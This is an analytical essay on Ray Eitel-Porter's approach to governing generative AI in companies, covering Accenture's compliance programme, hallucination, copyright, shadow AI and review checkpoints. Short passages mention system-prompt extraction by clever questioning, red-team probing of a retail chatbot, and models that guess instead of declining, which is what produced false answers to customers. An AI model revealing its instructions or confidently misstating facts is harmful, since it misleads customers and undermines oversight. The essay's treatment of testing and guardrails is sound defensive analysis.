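# Ray Eitel-Porter on Governing Generative AI in Companies

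## Eitel-Porter's work and his approach before ChatGPT

Ray Eitel-Porter is an adviser on artificial intelligence who led the responsible AI practice at the global consulting firm Accenture and co-wrote *Governing the Machine* (2025), a book on how companies can manage the risks of AI. His work on AI governance inside organisations covers which uses of AI a company allows, what tests a system must pass before anyone relies on it, and who is accountable when it goes wrong. Some large companies had been working on these questions for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text in reply to typed requests, on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content by working out a probable output from patterns in its training data. ChatGPT's release raised the same questions for firms that had never built an AI system of their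 own.

### Career

Eitel-Porter came to the field from business. According to Champions Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for his talks, he studied modern languages at Oxford, took an MBA at INSEAD, ran the German office of L.E.K. Consulting and headed a small software company. The agency says he joined Accenture in 2013, ran its Applied Intelligence business in the UK and Ireland from 2017, and was global head of responsible AI from 2020 to 2024, so he held that post before and after ChatGPT's release. The agency's page is marketing, but IRM UK's speaker biography, *Ray Eitel-Porter*, also gives 2024 as the year he left his full-time role to write and advise independently.

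Arnab Chakraborty also spoke for Accenture on the subject in those years. He was the firm's speaker at a Fortune magazine event on AI risk in October 2023, and *Capturing AI benefits* (Kell, 2023) identified him as senior managing director of global responsible AI. In May 2024, Accenture (2024) named him its first chief responsible AI officer. It is unclear how he and Eitel-Porter divided the work before then. Eitel-Porter's main achievement at the firm was its internal compliance programme for AI, and *Ray Eitel-Porter*, a profile from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes him as its designer.

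Eitel-Porter's book *Governing the Machine* came out on 28 October 2025. EqualAI's *Governing the Machine Book Launch* (2025) identifies his co-authors as Paul Dongha, head of responsible AI at the bank NatWest, and Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI. He had earlier published "Beyond the Promise" (2020), an article on putting AI ethics into practice, and co-written *Ethics@Work*, a book about workplace dilemmas. He is also a senior research associate at the Intellectual Forum of Jesus College, Cambridge. Concern about data privacy first drew him to responsible AI, according to the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026).

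In 2024 he founded Lumyz Advisory, a consultancy on AI risk and governance, and he remains a senior adviser to Accenture. He and Accenture both sell the kind of advice he recommends. That is a reason to want evidence for the advice from people who don't sell it, though it doesn't suggest the advice is wrong.

### Trustworthy AI, responsible AI and AI governance

People in the field use "trustworthy AI", "responsible AI" and "AI governance" more or less interchangeably. In a December 2025 podcast interview, Arkaro Insights' *How to Use AI Without It Going Wrong*, Eitel-Porter explained how he and his co-authors distinguish them. Trustworthy AI is the goal, which he described as "people trust AI for good reason". Responsible AI is the set of practices a company uses to reach that goal. AI governance is the people, processes and technology that put those practices into effect. In their book,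 Eitel-Porter, Dongha and Vogel similarly describe governance frameworks as rules, standards and oversight that steer how an organisation develops and uses AI.

One of his own cases shows the difference, though he did not apply these terms to it. He sits on the AI governance and ethics committee of the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, a British body of about 300 people that handles complaints about local government and social care. A single complaint can bring in hundreds of badly labelled documents, which an investigator has to put in order before reading. The organisation has been looking at using AI to sort them. Trustworthy AI here would mean that investigators rely on the sorted file and are right to do so. The rule that humans make all decisions, with the AI confined to sorting, is a responsible practice. Governance is what gets staff to follow the rule even when they are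 busy, through the committee that oversees it and the compulsory workshop that teaches it.

The words "for good reason" matter most in this scheme, because the goal requires not only that employees trust the AI system but also that the system deserve their trust. An internal campaign could raise employees' trust without bringing the company any nearer the goal.

Eitel-Porter's earlier definition of responsible AI was looser. He discussed the term on the London Futurists podcast in December 2022, and *Ray Eitel-Porter*, a write-up by the host, Calum Chace, defines it as the implementation of a company's own values with regard to AI. Chace writes that Eitel-Porter avoided the phrase "AI ethics" because once a question is framed as ethical, anyone who disagrees looks like a bad person as well as a mistaken one, and the discussion becomes more heated for no benefit. "AI safety" would have worked,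 but people worried about the long-term dangers of very advanced AI were already using it. If Chace's wording is faithful, the 2025 definition sets a higher standard, because a company could live up to poor values perfectly and still give nobody a good reason to trust its systems.

### The four pillars

The clearest account of his approach before ChatGPT comes from an online Fortune event in October 2022, about eight weeks before the chatbot appeared. As Gill (2022), in *How executives can prioritize ethical innovation and data safety in A.I*, reported it, he set out four "pillars" that Accenture had drawn from its work with clients:

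- principles and governance, which state what the company will and will not do with AI;
- policies and controls, which turn those statements into rules for actual projects;
- technology and platforms, the tools with which staff apply the rules;
- culture and training, so that people at every level know their part and accept it.

Eitel-Porter thought that most clients by then had some set of principles but struggled to put them into practice. He also insisted that the work was "definitely not just something for a data science team". Naba Banerjee of Airbnb, who spoke at the same event, proposed funding as a fifth pillar, to pay for the other four.

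Eitel-Porter answered by citing an Accenture survey of 850 senior executives around the world. Only 6% had put responsible AI into operation, while 77% called doing so a top priority. On Banerjee's point, 80% said they were allocating 10% of their AI and analytics budgets to it over the next few years, and 45% said 20%. (The shares total more than 100%, so the 80% presumably includes everyone who planned to spend at least 10%.) He found this "really encouraging" and took it as a sign of strong commitment.

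That reading seems generous. A survey of intentions can show what executives think a well-run company should be planning, but not whether anybody spent the money, and respondents can easily call responsible AI a priority without acting on it. The 6% is more informative because it amounts to an admission of falling short, although it too rests on the executives' own judgement of their firms. Later figures from Accenture do little to support the optimism. In October 2023 Kell cited Accenture research as showing that 95% of executives thought AI risk management should be a top priority and that 6% of organisations felt ready for it. In a later case study Accenture put the share of companies with fully operational responsible AI at 2%. These figures don't establish a trend, because the second 6% may come from the same survey and the 2% reflects a stricter test, but they give no sign that the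 budgets of 2022 had led to working programmes.

The London Futurists episode of December 2022 describes how this worked in practice. No company has a policy for every ethical question that AI will raise, and people's ethical positions are often vague or contradictory. In Chace's summary, Eitel-Porter's answer was a process that identifies problems early and keeps relatively junior staff from settling sensitive ones alone. Most companies already had a structured procedure for building machine-learning systems, with set questions at each stage, such as whether the project was an appropriate use of AI at all or whether the company should use face recognition in that setting. The project team passed questions it could not settle up an escalation path, which often had an ethics board at the top. Some boards could make decisions while others could only advise, and some had outside members. On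 this account, diversity of background and experience was one mark of a successful board.

All of this assumes that AI enters a company as a project. The systems that Accenture's clients were then deploying improved production, logistics or customer service, and Eitel-Porter acknowledged that much of the work was closer to advanced analytics than to AI that learns while in use. Such a project has a budget, a team and a sequence of stages, and people can stop at each stage to ask questions. London Futurists' episode *Developing responsible AI, with Ray Eitel-Porter* (2022) came out on 7 December, a week after ChatGPT's public release. Its listed topics range from ethics boards and the EU's planned AI law to competing intuitions of fairness, but do not include ChatGPT.

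### Accenture's compliance programme

The programme Eitel-Porter designed for Accenture itself is the fullest worked example of this approach. The company outlines it in a case study, *Accenture's blueprint for responsible AI*, which is corporate publicity. The case study does not name Eitel-Porter and quotes only Chakraborty.

The programme is based on seven principles, which Accenture applies to its internal systems and to its work with clients, partners and suppliers. The company promises to identify and manage AI's effects on people, to treat groups equitably, and to disclose its use of AI so that people can understand and evaluate the results. It also promises to act against harm when it deploys a system, to document who is responsible for what, to comply with the law while protecting data and systems from attack, and to limit AI's effect on the planet.

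Four steps then give the principles some force. First, Accenture made its leaders aware of the issue, set up a governance structure with policies and standards, and formed a team from several disciplines. By 2023, Kell reported, decisions on AI came from a steering committee that included the chief executive, the chief technology officer, the general counsel and the chief operating officer. Second, the company made a preliminary assessment of its risks, reviewed the relevant regulation and how authorities enforced it, and created a procedure for screening and assessing AI. The third step turned all this into a standing compliance programme. Accenture built controls into its existing systems and processes, developed testing tools, set standards for the AI it buys from others, and wrote training to suit different roles. Fourth comes monitoring, both of individual use cases after they go live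 and of whether the compliance programme itself is working. (A use case is one particular purpose for which an organisation uses an AI system.)

A team that wants to use AI to sort job applications, for example, would presumably go through a screening, a closer assessment if the screening raised concerns, tests and controls before launch, and checks afterwards. The case study contains no thresholds for these stages and does not state how many proposals Accenture stopped or changed. It shows that the company has a procedure, but an outsider cannot judge from it whether the procedure catches bad uses of AI.

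Accenture does not date the parts either, so what came before generative AI can only be inferred. The basic structure almost certainly did, because the principles, controls, tools and training match the four pillars that Eitel-Porter described in October 2022, and bias, privacy and explainability were the standard worries about AI at the time. This shows that the ideas were older than ChatGPT, but not that Accenture had finished putting them into effect. The additions are easier to identify, since the page lists dangers such as hallucinations (false or invented content that a generative model presents as fact) and the question of whether one company may use another's copyrighted web pages to train a large language model, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT.

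The change is clearest in Accenture's training. In one version of the case study, Accenture describes mandatory ethics and compliance training for the 30,000 people "most directly involved with AI", about 4% of its workforce if Champions Speakers' figure of 750,000 employees is right. In another version, evidently later, Accenture omits the number and also describes new courses on ethics and AI for all its staff.

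### How generative AI reached every employee

Eitel-Porter calls machine learning that finds patterns in data in order to predict or classify "traditional AI", and in the Arkaro Insights interview he compared it to a much more sophisticated regression analysis. A typical example is a bank's credit model, which estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income and debts. The bank can later check these estimates against who actually defaulted. A generative model also learns from past data, but it produces new content. If the bank asks one for a letter explaining why it refused a loan, the model generates the letter piece by piece, each time selecting from what is likely to come next given the request and the text so far. Thousands of different letters would be acceptable, so the bank has no single correct letter to check the result against, which is part of the reason such output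 is hard to control.

The two also enter a company in different ways. A credit model needs the bank's own records, specialists to build it and engineers to connect it to other systems, so many people know about it before it affects a customer. ChatGPT needed only a web browser and a request in ordinary language. It could draft a contract, summarise a meeting or write computer code, so it was of some use in nearly every job, and an employee could try it without asking anyone. Because there was no project, there were none of the stages at which companies had questioned earlier systems. The Road to Accountable AI's *Ray Eitel-Porter, Co-Author of Governing the Machine* (2026), the summary of a podcast interview, says that ChatGPT's release "transformed enterprise attitudes toward AI" and that, as adoption sped up, companies encountered hallucinations, unreliable results and damage to their reputations.

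### What survives from 2023 and 2024

That account dates from more than three years after the event. Searches found no article or interview by Eitel-Porter from 2023, only corporate text in which Accenture advised companies that their AI strategy should cover every kind of AI they planned to use, and that generative tools should be "responsible and compliant by design". He may well have contributed to this advice, but his name does not appear on it.

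In July 2024, Eitel-Porter joined a panel in Berlin, which WeAreDevelopers' *Ray Eitel-Porter* lists with a recording. In the panel, *Responsible AI in Practice*, Bosse, Saidze and colleagues discussed how new laws and press reports of AI failures had made responsible AI a concern for top executives, but the published summary does not attribute the points to individuals. In November he gave a seminar at Oxford. According to the abstract in *Ethics in AI Lunchtime Research Seminar* (Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, 2024), many people had considered responsible AI "a niche area" before ChatGPT. The abstract also raises the question of whether the choice between regulation and self-regulation is as simple as the two sides suggest, but leaves the answer for the talk.

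He also wrote an article for the AI Journal, "Lessons from the Frontline – Designing and Implementing AI Governance", which might have filled some of the gap. The Road to Accountable AI lists the title, but the text cannot be found. His traceable arguments about generative AI therefore begin in late 2025, with the book and the interviews he gave around it, and the public record doesn't show how soon after ChatGPT he formed them.

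## Why he thinks generative AI is harder to control

Eitel-Porter gave his fullest argument in the Arkaro Insights interview of December 2025. He said that generative AI makes new content, that its output is probabilistic, and that nobody can trace an output to a particular line of code, as a programmer can with ordinary software. He concluded that it is "much harder to understand, much harder to control" than traditional AI.

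The conclusion seems right, but probability and traceability do less to support it than he suggests.

### Probability and traceability

Traditional AI is probabilistic too. A bank's credit model, for example, might estimate an 8% chance that an applicant will default. But the model normally returns the same 8% however often the bank runs it, while a chatbot may answer one question in several ways. An extract from *Governing the Machine* on the website Thrive Global makes this narrower point, that repeating a request can produce different results.

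The variation comes from the last step in generating each word. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot how long they have to claim a refund, and the model gives "90 days" a probability of 60%, "30 days" 30% and "7 days" 10%. Over many conversations, customers will get all three answers. If the true limit is 30 days, the chatbot will be wrong 70% of the time. An engineer can remove most of the randomness by making the software always pick the most likely option, but the chatbot will then give the wrong answer, "90 days", almost every time.

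Randomness and error are therefore separate problems, and a company that fixes one may still have the other. A chatbot can word its answers differently in every conversation and still be right each time. A repeatable system mainly helps testers, who can expect a mistake to recur when they run the same test again.

Eitel-Porter compared the traceability of generative AI with that of computer code, but much traditional AI is also harder to trace than code. An analyst can read the dozen weights in a simple credit model, but not the thousands of interacting calculations in a complex one. In their book, Eitel-Porter, Dongha and Vogel discuss IMPACT, an algorithm that Washington DC's public schools used to evaluate teachers. It rated Sarah Wysocki, whom her principal and pupils' parents admired, as underperforming because her pupils' test scores had not risen as expected. It later emerged that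 some of the pupils' earlier scores may have been inflated. They describe the algorithm as opaque to both the administrators who used it and the teachers. They tell the story as a warning against relying on flawed systems, but it also shows that AI was opaque before generative AI. The opacity did not cause the mistake, because a transparent formula would have given Wysocki the same low score from the same bad data, though she could have challenged it more easily.

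Commercial arrangements make generative AI more opaque. Many companies rely on foundation models, large general-purpose models that firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build and sell access to. As the book points out, these suppliers typically don't share their training data or give full access to a model's inner workings. By contrast, a bank that built its own credit model can at least examine the data behind it.

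### Open-ended output and open-ended use

Eitel-Porter's argument depends mainly on the premise that generative AI makes something new. A credit model can only return a number between 0 and 1, so a bank can choose a cut-off, run the model on old loans and count the mistakes. If generative AI writes the letter explaining a refusal, the letter can go wrong in ways nobody has listed. It might give a false reason, promise an appeal that the bank doesn't offer or include another customer's details, and a test for one of these faults will not catch the others. The bank could restore control by letting the AI choose only from fifty approved letters, but the tool would then lose most of its usefulness. Eitel-Porter and his co-authors recognise this when they call the ability to generate new content both the greatest strength of generative AI and its greatest weakness.

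Companies often try to strike a balance with the system prompt, hidden instructions that the software adds to every user's request. Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom (2026) warn that a badly designed one is a "single point of failure", which can spread errors and security weaknesses across the organisation. A prompt can also be too strict. In their example, a hiring manager asks for a lively job advertisement and gets legally safe boilerplate that would not attract the best candidates.

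The range of users and purposes matters as much. A credit model does one job for a few trained people, but an employee given a chatbot to summarise meetings can also ask it which of two colleagues to make redundant, and nobody will have tested it for that. Eitel-Porter didn't include this among his premises, but it is likely a better reason than probability to think companies need new controls.

### The person at the screen

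Eitel-Porter also distinguished generative AI from AI agents, which can carry out actions. He said generative AI has "a human in the loop by default", because it only puts text or a picture on a screen and a person then decides what to do with it.

That fairly describes an employee who asks for a draft and then edits it, but not a customer using a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest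 and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also did not accept that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

No employee saw the chatbot's answer before Moffatt relied on it. The only person involved was the customer, who had asked because he didn't know the policy. The chatbot only displayed text, but a company's statement to a customer can by itself have legal consequences.

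The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. The case is therefore poor evidence about hallucination. It still counts against Eitel-Porter's claim, because a generative chatbot on the same web page would also answer customers without review unless the company supplied a reviewer.

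### Hallucination

A language model produces false statements by the same process as true ones. One interviewee told Fortune (2024) that models are "trained to generate probabilistically plausible sentences, and those are not always true". The lawyers on Ropes & Gray's podcast for employers, *AI at Work* (2025), described fabricated citations as a typical result of relying too much on AI in professional fields such as finance and life sciences.

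The book's main case is Apple. In December 2024 an iPhone feature that summarised notifications displayed a false summary, under the BBC's name, saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Prosecutors had charged Mangione with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month. The feature was condensing genuine BBC alerts, although Eitel-Porter and his co-authors describe the headline as an invention with no article behind it. This makes the case more troubling than their version, because the error arose even though the system had accurate text to work from. Companies often try to prevent hallucinations by giving a model reliable documents, and Eitel-Porter recommends approved data sources for agents, but Apple's experience suggests that this will not remove the problem. It is also a second case in which generated text reached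 the public without an employee reviewing it first.

In their book, Eitel-Porter and his co-authors write that the unpredictability of generative AI "isn't a bug to be resolved" but an inherent feature, and that filtering inputs or reviewing outputs treats only the symptoms. Recent measurements complicate this conclusion. In its AA-Omniscience test, the testing firm Artificial Analysis asks leading models factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

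The rate is the share of false answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 false answers and declines 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% gives about 2 false answers and declines 38. A model with a high rate can still make few errors if it answers most questions correctly. The rate is also a poor guide to how often a model will misreport a document that an employee has given it, which was Apple's problem.

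Even so, a range from 4% to 59% is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies can only treat symptoms. Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, and buyers can compare the results, although none of these models scores zero and a customer can't alter how a supplier's model works. For a tool that answers staff questions about tax or safety rules, a company might reasonably choose the model that declines more often.

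### Intellectual property

There is no traceable statement on intellectual property by Eitel-Porter alone. The book he co-wrote lists infringement among the risks of generative AI, but the published extract does not explain it. Accenture's *A new era of generative AI for everyone* (2023), which gives the company's view and thanks Eitel-Porter as one of seven contributors, asks how a business will protect its own intellectual property and how it will avoid accidentally breaching other people's copyright when it uses ready-made models.

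A company may infringe someone else's rights by using a model's output. Developers train models on huge collections of text and images, many of them under copyright, and a model sometimes reproduces part of what it learned. A marketing department could publish the copied material without recognising it. *Welcome to Lowenstein AI*, a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a broader theory from lawsuits against AI developers that if the training was unlawful, customers who use the model's output may be infringing too.

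The best-documented case concerns a developer, Anthropic. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Another judge in the same district ruled for Meta that month in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

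European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the rights in German song lyrics that its models had memorised, and held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the chatbot's reproductions of them. At the start of 2026, companies that only use AI therefore had some reassurance but no general immunity. These were early rulings about developers, and under US law a company can infringe unknowingly by publishing a close copy of a protected work.

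A company can also face the opposite danger and lose control of work it regards as its own. US copyright law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not generally give a user enough control to count as the author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that a work authored solely by a machine gets no copyright. A firm that publishes an illustration straight from an image generator may therefore be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. An employee who substantially reworks the picture can still have rights in the human contribution.

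Other firms may also train their models on what a company has published, a concern Accenture raises in its case study. A broad reading of fair use makes the AI tools a company buys legally safer to use, but leaves the company less able to object when developers train on its reports.

### Data leakage and shadow AI

An employee can leak data by asking a chatbot for help. The text leaves the company as soon as the employee submits it, and the supplier may keep it. According to Santa Clara University's *Risks and Limitations of Generative AI*, written for its staff and students, the supplier of a consumer product could also use a prompt as training data, and the model could conceivably reveal it to someone else. The university adds that a paid subscription does not guarantee privacy. Sharing the text may do legal damage even if no other user sees it. According to Ropes & Gray, it could waive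 attorney-client privilege, which protects legal advice from disclosure in court.

The standard example is Samsung, where three employees put confidential material into ChatGPT, including source code and notes of internal meetings (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2023, *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate*). The news broke in April 2023, and Bloomberg reported in May that Samsung had banned such tools from company devices. Nobody had attacked Samsung, and ChatGPT had not malfunctioned. There is no known report of the material appearing in another user's answers, so the documented harm is the disclosure. Renieris and colleagues write that the news led companies such as JPMorgan and Verizon to block chatbots, but the article they cite on JPMorgan dates from February, so the bank was already worried before the Samsung news.

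Blocking a chatbot doesn't stop employees from using it on their own phones. Using AI tools for work without the employer's approval is known as shadow AI, and the host of the Arkaro Insights interview, Mark Blackwell, asked Eitel-Porter about it. Blackwell recalled from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report that up to 90% of employees used their own chatbot accounts for business, while use of the official tools was about 40%. He said he might have the numbers wrong. Eitel-Porter agreed that the behaviour was understandable, but neither repeated nor corrected the figures.

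Blackwell did have the figures wrong. In *The GenAI Divide* (2025), Challapally, Pease and colleagues reported that workers at over 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, and that 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. A company with only a handful of such workers would count towards the 90%. They also wrote that almost everyone used a language model in some form, but their evidence came from interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences. That evidence supports the weaker claim that shadow AI is common, but it cannot show what share of employees use it.

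Eitel-Porter told Blackwell that companies should install technical guardrails but could not rely on them, because chatbots were already widespread and would soon be more so. "The only answer", he said, was to get individuals to understand how they have to behave and why. He compared this with phishing. Firewalls and filters stop only some phishing emails, so companies also train their staff and send them fake ones. Anyone who clicks a link in one sees a warning, and may have to take an extra course after doing it again. Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, then responsible AI lead at the consultancy PwC, had similarly told Fortune in 2024 that everyone in an organisation needs a baseline of training.

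The comparison with phishing is apt in that both problems depend on what one person does in a few seconds, often out of the security team's sight. But it is less encouraging than Eitel-Porter intended, because phishing training doesn't work very well. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff.

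Employees also have a motive to misuse generative AI, whereas nobody wants to click on a phishing link. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot gets a useful summary and may finish work an hour earlier. Knowing the rule doesn't remove that temptation, but an approved tool that works equally well might, which suggests that training is not the only answer and perhaps not the main one. Eitel-Porter came close to this point when he told Blackwell that companies want their people to use the technology because that is how they get value from it.

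### Misuse by employees and outsiders

Employees can also misuse company-approved tools, and what counts as misuse depends partly on the company's own rules. Eitel-Porter mentioned that Nestlé has publicly promised not to create pictures of food with AI so that customers can trust that the food they see is real. A designer there who generated a picture of a chocolate bar would break the promise even if the picture were accurate, lawful and made with approved software. His remedy for such misuse is again training, so that people take "personal ownership" of what they should and shouldn't do with AI.

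Outsiders pose a different problem because a company can't train them. Some attack the company's own AI system. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe how clever questioning can make a chatbot reveal its hidden system prompt, including the instructions meant to restrict its behavior. Others use generative AI to deceive staff. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call on which the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, and the employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in fifteen transfers.

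Eitel-Porter has made no traceable statement about attacks of this kind, except that phishing emails "are written very well these days". Accenture was more direct in 2023. It expected criminals to use generative AI for malicious code and "the perfect phishing email", and asked how companies would verify identity when proof depends on a voice or a face. At Arup, ordinary wariness was enough to doubt the email but not the video. A rule that staff confirm large payments by calling a known number would have protected the firm better, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the fake.

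## How he would change a company's AI governance

Eitel-Porter mainly proposes building AI governance into the procedures staff use to buy, test and run AI systems. The Road to Accountable AI's summary of his March 2026 interview describes a move from "static principles to operational controls", such as checkpoints in the workflow, red teaming and technical guardrails. A control can stop the launch of a bad chatbot when a principle like "we are honest with customers" would not. For example, the finance department could withhold money for a chatbot until a named manager has filed the test results.

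Policies and controls were already among his four pillars in 2022, so the change is mostly in emphasis. Lowenstein's *AI Governance Is Not Policy It Is Infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's working paper, describes a similar shift "from policy to operational proof". This proof consists of records that systems produce during work, such as logs and support tickets.

Eitel-Porter still sees a role for principles. In the Arkaro Insights interview, he advised companies to base their AI principles on values their staff already know. A drug company would stress patients' health and a petrochemical company would stress safety, so that employees recognise the principles as their own.

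### A customer-service chatbot, step by step

Suppose a retailer of household appliances wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries, returns and guarantees. The steps in this example follow the podcast summary and the chapter order of *Governing the Machine*, which covers inventory, checkpoints and assessment, then controls, then software platforms.

The head of customer service, who wants the chatbot, registers it in an inventory of the company's AI use cases. The entry records what the chatbot is for, who will use it, whose model it runs on and what data it can reach. A central team then rates its risk. Eitel-Porter thinks scrutiny should grow with the potential for harm. The chatbot would therefore get more scrutiny than a tool that suggests titles for internal presentations, because it deals with the public, has access to customers' addresses and could cost a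 customer money by misstating a guarantee. It would get less than a system that decides who may buy on credit.

He wants staff to describe what a system is for rather than rate its risk, because they have an incentive to rate it low. A head of customer service, for example, knows that "high risk" means more forms and a later launch, so she has every reason to choose "low", and she may sincerely believe it. If she instead has to state whether the public will use the chatbot and whether it can see their addresses, a colleague can check her answers, and she needs no technical knowledge to give them.

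This method is weak because a system's purpose can change. Pranav Rai, a lawyer at Hitachi Energy, warns that tools brought in for drafting may later be used in personnel matters, sometimes without anyone deciding on it (Rai, in *Taming generative AI*). If the retailer later lets its chatbot approve refunds, the original description and rating are out of date. The company therefore has to repeat the process from the start whenever a system's purpose changes.

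A checkpoint is a stage at which work stops until someone approves it. Accenture advises companies to assess generative AI use cases during design, and a book on AI governance published by Manning distinguishes this design review from a second review before launch. At the design review, the retailer might find that the chatbot can open any customer's order and that only a written instruction forbids this. The reviewers would withhold approval until it could open only the logged-in customer's orders. The launch review then confirms that the testers tried the version the reviewers approved.

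Red teaming comes between the two. Testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They might pretend to be angry customers, ask for a neighbour's delivery date or press the chatbot to promise a refund that the retailer doesn't offer. They have to repeat their attempts because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a trick works 2% of the time, one attempt has a 2% chance of exposing the fault, and a hundred attempts have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). For each trick, the testers would need about 150 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%.

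Guardrails are technical limits on what a system may take in, produce or do. The retailer's software could delete card numbers before they reach the model, block answers that misstate the official refund period, and refer injury complaints to a human. These limits apply to every conversation, including those testers didn't foresee, but each catches only the kind of fault it was designed to catch.

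After a small initial release, the company monitors the chatbot by reading samples of conversations and tracking complaints. It also needs to repeat the tests when the supplier updates the model or the returns policy changes. Companies seem to be weakest at this stage. At a roundtable on AI governance held by the law firm Loeb in February 2026, participants said that oversight often concentrated on the review before launch, and that fewer organisations had mature processes for monitoring, managing new versions or reassessing risk. They also said that some tools and use cases were never reviewed.

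### Who leads and who answers for the risk

Eitel-Porter gives different answers on who should lead the governance programme and who should be responsible for a particular system.

He told Arkaro Insights that it doesn't matter much which department the programme's leader comes from. Leaders used to come from data or technology, and later more often from legal and privacy teams. He would prefer someone responsible for profit and loss, who would naturally see governance as a way to help reach business targets, but he finds such people harder to recruit. Whoever leads must be committed and have a budget and enough political influence to make departments work together.

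Others in the field give reasons to take the last two conditions seriously. Ravit Dotan, another guest on The Road to Accountable AI, argued that companies have put AI ethics into separate teams without power or resources, and that incentives discourage engineers from raising concerns. *Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a 2024 summit of company representatives, similarly reports that misaligned goals within organisations discouraged investment in proper AI processes. Eitel-Porter's co-author Miriam Vogel helped write the proceedings, so they aren't fully independent support.

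The executive who wants a system and signs off its business case is responsible for it, according to the host's summary of another podcast episode, *Ray Eitel-Porter: Governing the Machine*. At the retailer, that is the head of customer service, who gets the credit if the chatbot shortens waiting times but also has to answer for it if the chatbot tells a customer about a guarantee that doesn't exist. The IT department, the lawyers and the supplier can advise her, but they can't judge whether the benefit to her department is worth the risk.

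This arrangement also gives her a reason to describe the chatbot honestly, since she will bear the blame for a danger she concealed. But that reason may be weak, because the savings show up in this year's results, while a serious failure might come after she has changed jobs. So it is even more important that someone else rates the risk.

The same summary gives boards three questions: who is accountable for the company's AI, whether the company knows everywhere it uses AI, and whether its training has prepared staff to work with AI safely and effectively. The second question is the hardest to answer truthfully, because an inventory lists only what people register and so, by definition, misses shadow AI. A board could get satisfactory answers to all three and still not know whether the controls work. It would do well to also ask how many proposals the reviewers changed or rejected in the past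 year, and what went wrong with the systems they approved.

### Existing processes, or generative AI first

Eitel-Porter advises companies to adapt their existing procurement, legal, compliance and risk processes rather than add a new AI bureaucracy. The retailer's buyers, for example, already send suppliers a questionnaire about data security. They could add questions about whether the supplier trains its models on customers' conversations and how much notice it gives before changing the model.

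Joshi, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations*, also recommend building governance into existing workflows, with checkpoints from development to monitoring. The white paper draws on a literature review and weekly discussions with industry experts, so it shows that informed people agree with the advice but doesn't test it. Participants at Loeb's roundtable said that companies with mature privacy programmes could add AI oversight to them, but those without such foundations had to build the basics while already dealing with AI risks.

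Rai would instead start with generative AI, setting a few enforceable rules about which data must never go into public tools, which tools are approved, and the review of output before anyone uses it. He argues that many company-wide frameworks suit organisations that develop their own AI, while most companies' main exposure comes from employees using tools that others built. Companies that adopt these frameworks anyway end up with "abstraction without control", or with rules that staff quietly ignore. Heavier controls can follow once the company sees how people use the tools.

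The two approaches suit different cases. An employee may ask a chatbot for twenty unrelated things in a day, and no company could register and rate each one, so Rai's short list of rules is more practical there. But his rules would not be enough for the retailer's chatbot, because nobody can review its answers before customers read them. A bank that already uses a credit model can't reasonably put off governing it. Rai's case for putting generative AI first depends on his claim that it is the only form of AI most organisations use at scale, but he gives no figures to support this.

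Some expert opinion supports treating generative AI differently. In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 19 experts whether most responsible AI programmes were unprepared for the risks of new generative tools, and 12 agreed that they were (MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Responsible AI Programs Ready for Generative AI?*). Many of them also thought that the established principles still applied. One panellist, Richard Benjamins of Telefónica, said a programme that assesses the technology without a specific use case in mind is unsuitable for generative AI, because the impact depends on the use. Eitel-Porter holds a similar view. The panel did not measure how any programme performed.

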